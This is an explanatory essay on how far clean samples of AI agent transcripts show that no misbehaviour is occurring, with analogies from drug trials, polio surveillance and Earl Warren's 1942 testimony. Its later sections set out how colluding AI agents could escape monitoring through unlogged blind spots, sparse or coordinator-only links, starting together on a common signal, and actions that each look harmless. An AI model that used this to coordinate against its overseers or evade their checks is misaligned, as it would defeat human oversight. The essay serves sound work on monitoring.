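An informative prior can largely determine a Bayesian estimate without anyone noticing. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with the old agent's risk as its mean and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that. The distribution that fits these modest-sounding assumptions, Beta(0.042, 27.96), implies an 89 percent chance that the new agent is safer before anybody has received it. After 167 patients without a reaction, that chance rises only to 96 percent, and the ceiling on the new agent's risk is 0.11 percent, below the old agent's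 known risk of 0.15 percent. A doctor who saw only the ceiling could take it as good evidence that the new agent is safer, even though most of that confidence comes from the prior. An AI company that reports a Bayesian estimate should therefore publish the prior as well, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the transcripts.

Winkler and colleagues also argue that a deliberately cautious estimate can lead to a reckless decision. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of being ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the programme had not yet had a false positive. Someone who cautiously used the rule-of-three ceiling of 3/13,000 would put her chance of being ill at a little under 2 percent, because a higher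 false-positive rate makes any positive result more likely to be an error. Using a prior based on what experts knew about such tests gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3 percent chance that she was ill, about three times as high.

A security team could make the same mistake. If its monitor has checked 13,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm and then flags another session, a team that assumes a worst-case false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the flag. Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to be candid at every step, report the whole distribution, and leave caution to the decision-makers.

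### When one case is too many

The importance of a ceiling of 300 sessions depends on what happens in them. If each is a skipped test that costs $100 to fix, the worst case is $30,000, and the company can stop reading transcripts. If each is a break-in at another firm that costs $100 million, the worst case is $30 billion, and even the informative prior's mean of 50 sessions gives $5 billion. These last two figures are enormous because 100,000 transcripts are far too few to show anything useful about an event that might happen once in ten years, so neither is a forecast.

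The calculation can also start from the loss the company is willing to bear. Suppose it can accept an average of $1 million a year from break-ins. At $100 million each, that allows one break-in every hundred years, or one in a billion sessions. By the rule of three, the company would need 3 billion clean transcripts, or 300 years of sessions, to show that the rate is this low.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same problem in aircraft software. Its example is a flight control program allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this standard fails, on average, about once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait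 to 114 years, but one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate with any precision.

Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers remove bugs one at a time, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first bug fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. The trend implied that engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

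The obstacle is smaller where engineers can test a system much faster than people use it. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that takes one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. AI companies can run many copies of an agent at once in simulated tasks, so they have some of this speed advantage. But someone still has to judge each run correctly, and the simulated tasks have to resemble the real ones.

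### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

A company needs many more transcripts to measure a rate than to put a ceiling on it. If a fraction p of transcripts are bad, about 3/p random picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Measuring p to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 384 bad transcripts, and so 384/p picks, which is 128 times as many. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about measuring how often models recite training texts almost word for word.

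Researchers have therefore looked for information in the answers where nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, start from the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply with the same request one time in a million. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and it can be high or low even if every answer so far has been a refusal. Their forecast has five steps:

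1. Draw a set of evaluation queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of its rarity.
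5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, for example one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have 10^−2 and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have 10^−1. A company that tested 1,000 queries and found no probability above one in 10,000 should then expect that, among 100,000 queries, one will elicit the misbehaviour one time in ten.

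The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They support this choice by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, and by checking that it works.

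For the main test, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get harmful information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared these with the results on larger sets. In a second test, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The alternative method in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

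| What they forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the harmful queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight line does better throughout, but an error of 1.7 still means a forecast is off by a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. This is accurate enough to warn a company that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but not nearly accurate enough to certify a rate of one in a billion. The tests also covered deployments only up to about a thousand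 times the size of the evaluation set, and a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured harmful answers in general, using 313 harmful questions and five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74 percent drew at least one harmful answer when it answered each question 10,000 times with the usual randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

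An AI judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. With 10,000 answers per question, a judge that mislabelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63 percent of the questions by mistake. But the same judge flagged far fewer questions for Olmo, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's 74 percent.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the adjustment. If a harmful answer is a thousand times more likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from brute-force sampling. An outside auditor would find it hard to use because it requires access to the model's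 weights, the numbers set during training. It also depends on the judge, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge fails to recognise.

Other researchers work towards a rare event in stages. If one case in ten passes each of nine stages, one in a billion passes them all, and it is much easier to measure nine chances of one in ten than one chance in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried this on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Older methods that search for inputs triggering the event often found none and gave an estimate of exactly zero, the same failure as in ordinary sampling. Some other methods tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider acceptable, or even preferable, where missing a catastrophe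 is much worse than a false alarm. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to larger models by devoting more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem likely to end badly.

Measuring each query better doesn't help if the evaluation leaves out the queries that matter. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, it had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully. The most dangerous of 25 innocent rewordings raised that chance to 19 percent. They also tested an extreme-value forecast on reworded questions and found it reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question will usually have fallen on both sides of the split, and the test shows little about how reliable the forecast is for new kinds of questions.

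*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how Jones and colleagues' forecast can fail. The forecast depends on the line staying straight out to the size of the deployment, and on the evaluation set including the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. If a dangerous kind makes up one query in 100,000, an evaluation of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, while a deployment of 10 million will contain about 100. The ten highest scores in the evaluation then all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low even though both sets came from the same source.

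Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, using it to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high, which random error tends to cause when the line is straight. The difference may arise because Jones and colleagues generated their queries from a common template, while real users' prompts vary much more.

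Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also acknowledge that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

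The training required examples of the dangerous kind of query, or at least a source of them. For agents that work together, a company may not have any. Suppose an agent misbehaves only after it finds a message from another agent proposing a joint plan. If no evaluation run contains such a message, the ten highest scores all come from agents working alone, and a line through them cannot forecast what an agent does when it receives that message.

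## When is finding nothing evidence that nothing is there?

Whether finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there depends on the quality of the search. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against reading too much into studies that find nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, gave a 2007 essay the opposite title, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. Both titles are right, but about searches of different quality.

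Altman and Bland were worried about small clinical trials. One of their examples compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them only a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile margin. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. By the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments also produces a significant result about 5 percent of the time. The researchers were therefore about as likely to find nothing whether or not the difference existed, so their result provided almost no evidence either way.

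Such mistakes can be harmful. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had shown a statistically significant benefit, but researchers who pooled the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent. Altman and Bland blame the many inconclusive trials for a long delay before doctors recognised the treatment's value.

Yudkowsky argues that if finding a sign of something would raise the probability that it exists, finding no sign must lower it. This is because the probability before a search is the average of the probabilities after finding a sign and after finding none, weighted by how likely each result is. The drop may be very small. Fossils form so rarely, for example, that a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence that no creature existed to fill it.

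### How much a clean search is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the drop. Let π be the probability that an organised group exists before anyone looks. Let S be the system sensitivity, the chance that the whole monitoring arrangement would find at least one sign of the group if it existed. Unlike the examiners' sensitivity *s*, S also depends on coverage and sampling. If examiners follow up every alarm until they know whether it is genuine, they find nothing either because there is no group (probability 1 − π) or because there is one and they missed it (probability π(1 − S)). Therefore:

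P(present | nothing found) = π(1 − S) / (1 − πS)

If 100 of 1,000 AI companies have a group of agents working together against instructions, π is 10 percent. If S is 0.3, monitoring exposes 30 of the groups and misses 70. That leaves 970 companies with a clean record, and 70 of them, or 7.2 percent, have a group. If S is 0.95, monitoring misses only 5 groups, so 5 of the 905 companies with a clean record, or 0.6 percent, have one.

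| Probability of a group before the search | After a clean search, S = 0.05 | S = 0.3 | S = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 49% | 41% | 4.8% |

Altman and Bland's slogan fits a search with S = 0.05, which leaves every starting probability almost unchanged, while Yudkowsky's fits a search with S = 0.95. The starting probability matters as well. A company that had good reason to put the chance that a group exists at 50 percent would still put it at almost 5 percent after a search with S = 0.95, while a company that started at 1 percent would end up lower even after a mediocre search.

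### Twelve clean months

Repeating a weak search can make it a strong one. Suppose the company with S = 0.3 finds nothing for a year. If the group has an independent 30 percent chance of exposure each month, it escapes all twelve months with probability 0.7^12, or 1.4 percent. The probability that a group exists then falls from π = 10 percent to about 0.15 percent.

This works only if the misses are due to chance, for example because the examiners happened to pick other transcripts. Misses can also have a lasting cause. Suppose that 30 percent of the groups that might exist would work on machines that keep logs, where the monitoring would expose them within a month, and 70 percent would work on machines that keep none. S is again 0.3 in the first month. But one clean month rules out every group on the logged machines, and in the remaining eleven months the company only checks the same machines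 again. The probability that a group exists stays at 7.2 percent however long the monitoring continues.

Real monitoring probably lies somewhere between. In the last column of this table, half the possible groups are permanently out of sight, and the other half have a 60 percent chance of exposure each month:

| Clean months | Misses are luck | Misses come from a fixed blind spot | Half and half |
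|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 0.15% | 7.2% | 5.3% |

The company's records look the same in all three cases, so it can't tell from them which case it is in. It has to find out separately what its monitoring can't see. If a share *b* of the possible groups would be in this blind spot, repeating the monitoring can't bring the probability below πb/(1 − π + πb). To get from 10 percent to under 1 percent, the company has to shrink the blind spot to less than about 9 percent of possible groups.

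A second monitor, like a second reading of the same transcripts, helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Two monitors with S = 0.3 each have a combined S of 0.51 if their misses are independent, and 0.3 if their misses are identical.

### Three years without polio

Before health officials declare that a disease has gone, they have to judge whether finding no cases means that there are no infections. This is especially difficult for polio because most infections cause no symptoms. Wild poliovirus type 1 paralyses only about one in 200 of the non-immune people it infects. Even if doctors report every case of paralysis, there is a 37 percent chance that 200 such infections will cause none. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 infections to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

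*Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (Eichner and Dietz, 1996) simulated how long poliovirus could spread unnoticed in a population of 200,000. After two years without a paralysed patient, the chance that silent infections were continuing could still be as high as 38 percent. It took more than three years without one to be 95 percent certain that the virus had died out locally, and after five years the chance that it was still spreading was between 0.1 and 1 percent.

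Three years without a detected case also became the minimum for official certification. The commission that certified the Americas, founded in 1990, had already required it, so the simulation supported an existing rule. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the commission also required adequate surveillance and vaccination coverage above 80 percent.

Eichner and Dietz assumed that every case of paralysis would be reported. When reporting is incomplete, officials need to know how incomplete it is. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) set out a general way to calculate this, which vets have since used widely. Before then, officials could quantify the results of a structured survey but had to weigh most other evidence by judgement.

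Analysts start with a design prevalence, the level of infection that surveillance has to be able to detect, because no practical system can rule out a single infected animal or person. They draw a scenario tree of every step between an infection and a positive test, and estimate the probability of each step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of detecting one infected individual. They use that and the design prevalence to work out the chance of detecting at least one, and combine the different kinds of surveillance into a single S. After a month with no detections, they use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the disease is gone. They reduce that probability a little, in case the disease has come back in from outside, and use the result as the starting point for the next month.

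*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Nigeria, month by month, across 774 local government areas. To find polio there, doctors send stool samples from children with sudden limb weakness to a laboratory, and health workers test wastewater. Stool sampling detects a child's infection only if the infection causes paralysis (0.5 percent), somebody reports the paralysis (about 90 percent in an area that just meets the reporting target), health workers collect usable samples (99 percent at best), and the laboratory finds the virus (97 percent). About one infection in 230 passes all four steps. Wastewater testing doesn't depend on paralysis, but in an average month it reached only about 3 percent of an area's population.

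Nightingale and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2016, Nigeria's surveillance as a whole had a 5 to 9 percent chance per month of detecting the virus if it was infecting one child in 100,000 in at least one area. Each month without a detection was therefore only weak evidence that the virus was absent, and any confidence had to come from combining many such months.

### Why Nigeria's clean record misled

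Nigeria's last known patient with wild polio fell ill on 24 July 2014. In *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, Famulare (2015) used the data available at the end of March 2015 to estimate an 84 percent chance that type 1, the only wild type likely to remain, was gone. If it was not, he put the probability of a new case by the end of 2015 at 95 percent (his abstract gives 99). Even on his most pessimistic assumptions, under which surveillance detected only half of all paralytic cases, finding no cases in 2015 would mean a 93 percent chance that the virus was gone.

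The rest of 2015 was clean, and in September the World Health Organization took Nigeria off its list of countries where polio was endemic. Then, on 10 August 2016, health officials reported two paralysed children in Borno, a north-eastern state with a years-long armed insurgency, and two more in September. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of these viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013, and that the four samples were only distantly related to one another. The virus had persisted in Borno rather than coming in from abroad. It had been spreading along several separate chains for about three years, as long as the minimum period for certification.

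A claim given an 84 percent probability will be wrong about one time in six, so Famulare's first estimate may have been wrong through bad luck. His forecast of a new case is harder to explain that way. The virus was still there, but the year ended without a case, an outcome his model gave at most a 5 percent chance.

The likely reason is one of Famulare's starting premises, that "we do not care where infected people are located". He assumed that surveillance was equally sensitive everywhere. In Borno, about half of all settlements had been out of reach for two years, and there was no polio work at all in the areas that insurgents held. A longer wait can make up for surveillance that misses half the cases everywhere, which Famulare's pessimistic scenario allowed for, but not for surveillance that misses every case in half the villages.

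Famulare used the same model to forecast that another strain, a type 2 virus descended from the oral vaccine, was probably still circulating. It was soon found in a wastewater sample from Kaduna State and a paralysed patient in the Federal Capital Territory, both places where surveillance was working.

Nightingale and colleagues calculated that in July 2016, after 23 months without a detection, their method would have given an 85 percent chance that wild polio was gone from Nigeria, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 90 percent. By August 2020, when the country's elimination of wild polio became official, the figure would have reached 98 percent. They consider both figures consistent with what happened, because only the second exceeds the 95 percent that would justify declaring elimination.

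But this is a fairly easy test, because the researchers knew both outcomes in advance. The result also depends on assumptions that they could have chosen differently. With a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the method would have given a high probability of freedom by the middle of 2015, while the virus was still spreading. The result also depends on the starting probability, which they set at 50 percent. With a constant S of 7 percent a month, 23 clean months raise a starting probability of 50 percent to 84 percent, close to their published figure, but raise 20 percent to only 57 percent and 90 percent to 98 percent.

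Their calculation also treats doctors' reports and wastewater tests as independent, although an insurgency can stop both. They acknowledge that this would overstate S. The usual quality checks did not expose the problem either, because most areas reported far more cases of limb weakness than the target required even while the virus was circulating.

Suppose an official in 2014 had thought there was a 50 percent chance that the virus was gone, a 25 percent chance that it survived in settlements nobody could visit, and a 25 percent chance that it survived somewhere else. However many months passed without a detection, the probability that the virus was gone could never have risen above 67 percent unless the virus or the people carrying it left those settlements.

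That is what happened in Borno, where all four children turned up in accessible areas, and the families of the two reported in September had fled there from areas that health workers couldn't enter. In *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019) explored how much such leaks matter by modelling an imaginary country of a million people, a tenth of whom belong to a poorly vaccinated group. If a fifth of the group's contacts are with outsiders, it makes little difference how closely anyone watches the group, because the virus keeps spreading to people whom doctors do watch. If the group is completely cut off and surveillance picks up one in ten of its paralytic cases, it takes almost six years to reach 95 percent confidence that the virus is gone. If surveillance picks up none of them, that confidence can't be calculated.

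They also found that in a completely isolated population of 4,000 people or fewer, poliovirus runs out of people to infect within five years. Knowing that a blind spot is small and isolated can therefore be as useful as monitoring it. But this argument depends on how polio spreads, and a gang or a group of AI agents may be able to last indefinitely in a very small blind spot.

The share of Borno's settlements that were inaccessible fell from 50 percent in May 2016 to 39 percent in November, according to the version of the report that Nnadi and colleagues published in the World Health Organization's weekly bulletin. (The summary of that version dates the related virus to 2011, but its main text agrees on 2013.) Reports of limb weakness in the state rose by 73 percent in 2016, partly because health workers could reach more people and partly because they were looking harder. There was also inconsistent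 reporting in some places that had been accessible all along, so the insurgency wasn't the only reason for the missed infections.

### Warren's ominous calm

People who have learned to distrust an absence of incidents can make the opposite mistake and treat it as proof of a hidden threat. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified to a congressional committee about the Japanese Americans in his state. There had been no sabotage and no sign of a fifth column, a group working secretly for the enemy. Many people found this reassuring, but Warren called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", in a passage that the website Digital History reprints as *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942). The absence of sabotage convinced him that saboteurs were waiting for a set moment, as the attackers of Pearl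 Harbor had.

Two days earlier, President Roosevelt had signed the order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Forty years later, a federal commission found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by any of them. But Warren's reasoning was already unsound in 1942, for reasons that don't depend on how things turned out.

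Suppose that before the war there was a 90 percent chance of no fifth column, a 5 percent chance of one that would start sabotage at once, and a 5 percent chance of one that would wait for an invasion. Suppose also that a fifth column of the impatient kind had a one in ten chance of doing nothing noticeable by February. After a quiet winter, the probabilities are:

| Possibility | Before | After no sabotage |
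|---|---|---|
| No fifth column | 90% | 94.2% |
| A fifth column that acts at once | 5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth column that waits | 5% | 5.2% |

Warren was right that the calm made a fifth column, if there was one, much more likely to be waiting (91 percent, up from 50). But the calm also lowered the chance that any fifth column existed, from 10 percent to 5.8. He treated evidence about what kind of fifth column there might be as evidence that there was one.

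Different starting probabilities would not have helped Warren. If there is no fifth column, it is certain not to commit sabotage, so the calm can't be more likely if there is one. At most, he could have claimed that the calm was no evidence either way. He would presumably also have taken an act of sabotage as a sign of a fifth column, and by Yudkowsky's averaging argument, sabotage and its absence can't both make a fifth column more probable.

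Warren was already warning in the spring of 1941, months before Pearl Harbor, that hostile powers were attempting fifth-column activities in America, according to a biographical article on the history site Bunk that quotes him. He became governor of California in 1943, as Wollenberg notes in *Dear Earl*, which may be why some retellings of the argument give him that title too early.

### When calm should raise suspicion

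Calm is evidence for an organised group only if it is more likely with the group than without it. This can happen where some trouble is normal and the group would suppress it, as the PCC may have done in São Paulo's favelas. Suppose a police district normally averages five violent incidents a month, but would average one if a gang controlled it. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in a month is e^−5, or 0.7 percent, without the gang and e^−1, or 37 percent, with it. A month with no incidents is therefore about 55 times as likely with the gang as without it.

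If the district ordinarily expects 0.1 incidents a month, and a gang would raise that to 0.5, the chance of a month with no incidents is 90 percent without the gang and 61 percent with it. A month with no incidents is then evidence against there being a gang, by a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. An analyst who doesn't know how many incidents to expect in each case can't tell whether a quiet month is evidence for or against a gang.

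Even a ratio of 55 to 1 may not be enough to conclude that a gang controls the district. If only one such district in 1,000 has a controlling gang, a month without incidents raises the probability to about 5 percent. The ratio also depends on how much the expected number of incidents varies from month to month. Suppose the ordinary average of five comes from equal numbers of busy months, with nine expected incidents, and quiet months, with one. The chance of a month with no incidents is then 18 percent without any gang, and the ratio falls from 55 to 2.

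A zero can also have a more mundane explanation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a gang has taken over the district, a 2 percent chance that the officer who keeps the log has stopped filling it in, and a 97 percent chance that nothing has changed. If the district normally averages five incidents a month, then after a month with none recorded, the chance of a gang rises to 12 percent and the chance of an abandoned log rises to 66 percent. The police chief should therefore check whether the log is still being kept before sending anyone to look for a gang.

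## What does organisation change about what a sample can find?

Organisation doesn't change how many bad transcripts a random sample contains on average. If 1,000 of the company's 10 million transcripts involve misbehaviour, examiners who read a random 1 percent will see about ten of them. But each of the ten may look harmless on its own, and the examiners may not notice that they belong together. Organisation can also make a clean sample much weaker evidence if the company drew it in batches or took it last month.

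### Touching a group and seeing its links

If five agents in a group each leave one transcript and the sampling rate q is 1 percent, examiners have a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.99^5) of reading at least one of the five. But to notice that two agents are working together, they may have to compare both transcripts. The chance of reading both transcripts in a given pair is q², or one in 10,000. Five agents form ten pairs, so the chance of reading at least two of the five transcripts is about 0.1 percent.

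Statisticians who study networks use the same rule. *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (2025), on estimating features of large networks from samples, gives the chance of observing a link as p² when each member enters the sample independently with probability p.

| Members, one transcript each | Average number read at q = 1% | Chance of reading at least one | Chance of reading two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
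| 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 33% | 6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Examiners will almost certainly read at least one transcript from a group of 1,000, but will probably miss a group of five entirely. Reading more transcripts raises the chance of finding two linked members faster than the chance of finding one. If the company reads 10 percent of transcripts instead of 1 percent, the chance of reading at least one of the five rises about eightfold, to 41 percent, while the chance of reading two or more rises about eightyfold, to 8 percent.

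Examiners who read transcripts from ten members of a group of 1,000 may still not see that the ten belong to a group. If every member is in contact with every other, the ten transcripts contain 45 linked pairs. If each member passes its work only to the next one, the whole group has only 999 links, and there is about a 90 percent chance that no two of the ten transcripts are linked. If all contact runs through one coordinator, there is a 99 percent chance that examiners don't read the coordinator's transcript. They would then have about ten unusual transcripts from agents that seemed unconnected.

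The q² rule applies only when examiners must read the transcripts at both ends of a link to see it. If a transcript shows a message and names the recipient, they need to read only one of the two, and the chance of seeing the link rises from 0.01 percent to almost 2 percent. *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling* (2018) compares an observer who sees only the links among sampled members with one who sees all the contacts of each sampled member, and therefore considerably more links. It describes the second case as realistic in many settings, such as social networks, where a profile lists the person's friends. Both cases can occur with AI agents. If agents write to a shared message board, as OpenAI's did in 2026, one transcript may contain posts by many others. But a file that one agent leaves and another picks up may look like ordinary work in both transcripts.

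The size of a group is also hard to estimate from the links in a sample. The standard correction divides the number of observed links by the chance of observing each one. At q = 1 percent, that chance is 1 in 10,000, so each observed link counts as 10,000. For a group of five with ten links, the estimate is therefore nearly always zero and otherwise at least 10,000. *Estimating network degree distributions under sampling* (2013) warns of severe problems when analysts naively infer each member's true number of contacts from this kind of sample.

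Searching for links also produces false ones. A 1 percent sample of the company's transcripts contains 100,000 transcripts, which form about 5 billion pairs. If one innocent pair in a million looks coordinated by accident, examiners who compare every pair will find about 5,000 false matches. Agents that run on the same model and do similar tasks will often write similar things without any contact, so accidental matches could easily be more common than one in a million.

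### Samples drawn in batches

Members of a group may share a machine, a customer or a task, so their transcripts often lie close together. This doesn't weaken a simple random sample, because every transcript has the same chance of selection wherever it is stored. If the company picks its 100,000 transcripts one at a time, the ceiling is still 300, even if any bad transcripts all come from the same machine.

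It may be more convenient to pick 1,000 batches of 100, such as everything one machine did in a day. Transcripts from the same batch tend to resemble one another, so after the first few the rest add less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of transcripts in a batch, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike transcripts in the same batch are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every batch is either entirely bad or entirely clean. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks.

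| ρ | Design effect | Independent checks | 95% ceiling on bad transcripts among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 50,250 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 9,170 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 1,980 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The row for ρ = 0.5 is easy to check by counting batches. This value roughly describes misbehaviour that affects half the transcripts in a few batches and none in the others. The company has 100,000 batches and found nothing in 1,000 of them, so by the rule of three up to 300 batches could be bad. With 50 bad transcripts in each, there could be up to 15,000 bad transcripts in total.

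A company that finds nothing can't calculate ρ from its sample, because every transcript in it has the same result. It has to take a value from earlier incidents or tests, and a new group may cluster differently. If the company reports "100,000 transcripts, no findings" without saying how it picked them, readers can't tell whether the ceiling is 300 or 30,000.

Sampling by batch can make it easier to see members of a group together. Suppose all five members of the small group worked on the same machine on the same day. A company that reads 1 percent of batches has a 1 percent chance of reading any of the members' transcripts, about a fifth of its chance when it picks transcripts singly. But if it does read one, it reads all five, so its chance of seeing at least two members together is about ten times as high. This advantage disappears if the members work on different machines.

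### Members who start together

Applying last month's ceiling to this month is reasonable if agents start to misbehave independently. Suppose each of the company's 10,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of starting in any given month. About 100 will start each month, and the number will seldom be below 80 or above 120.

Now suppose that all 10,000 would start on a common signal, which has a 1 percent chance of coming in any month. The average is still 100 starts a month, but in 99 months out of 100 there are none. The company has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without any misbehaviour. In such a year, examiners who read every transcript would correctly report that they had found none.

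When agents start misbehaving together, each month counts as only one independent observation, however many transcripts the examiners read. After 12 clean months, the company can rule out only a monthly chance of a joint start above 22 percent. But a joint start is much easier to notice once it happens. If each agent leaves one bad transcript, examiners who read 1 percent of transcripts will find about 100 bad ones in a month after finding none for years. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the group can do harm.

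Organised users of AI services have made such sudden changes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company MiniMax collected answers from Anthropic's Claude models to train its own. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers would probably have switched over weeks. An analyst who predicted the new model's share of this traffic from the previous week's sample would have been badly wrong.

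### Acts that look harmless one at a time

In the warehouse where nobody counts the stock, one clerk might leave a side door unlocked, another might move a pallet next to it, and a driver might park outside. A manager who watches only one of them sees nothing worth recording. Dividing the work this way lowers sensitivity (s) in the identity.

Reading more transcripts does little to make up for this. With s = 0.001, the ceiling after 100,000 clean transcripts is 300,000 bad ones among 10 million. If s is zero, there is no ceiling, and the company could read all 10 million without learning anything about the group.

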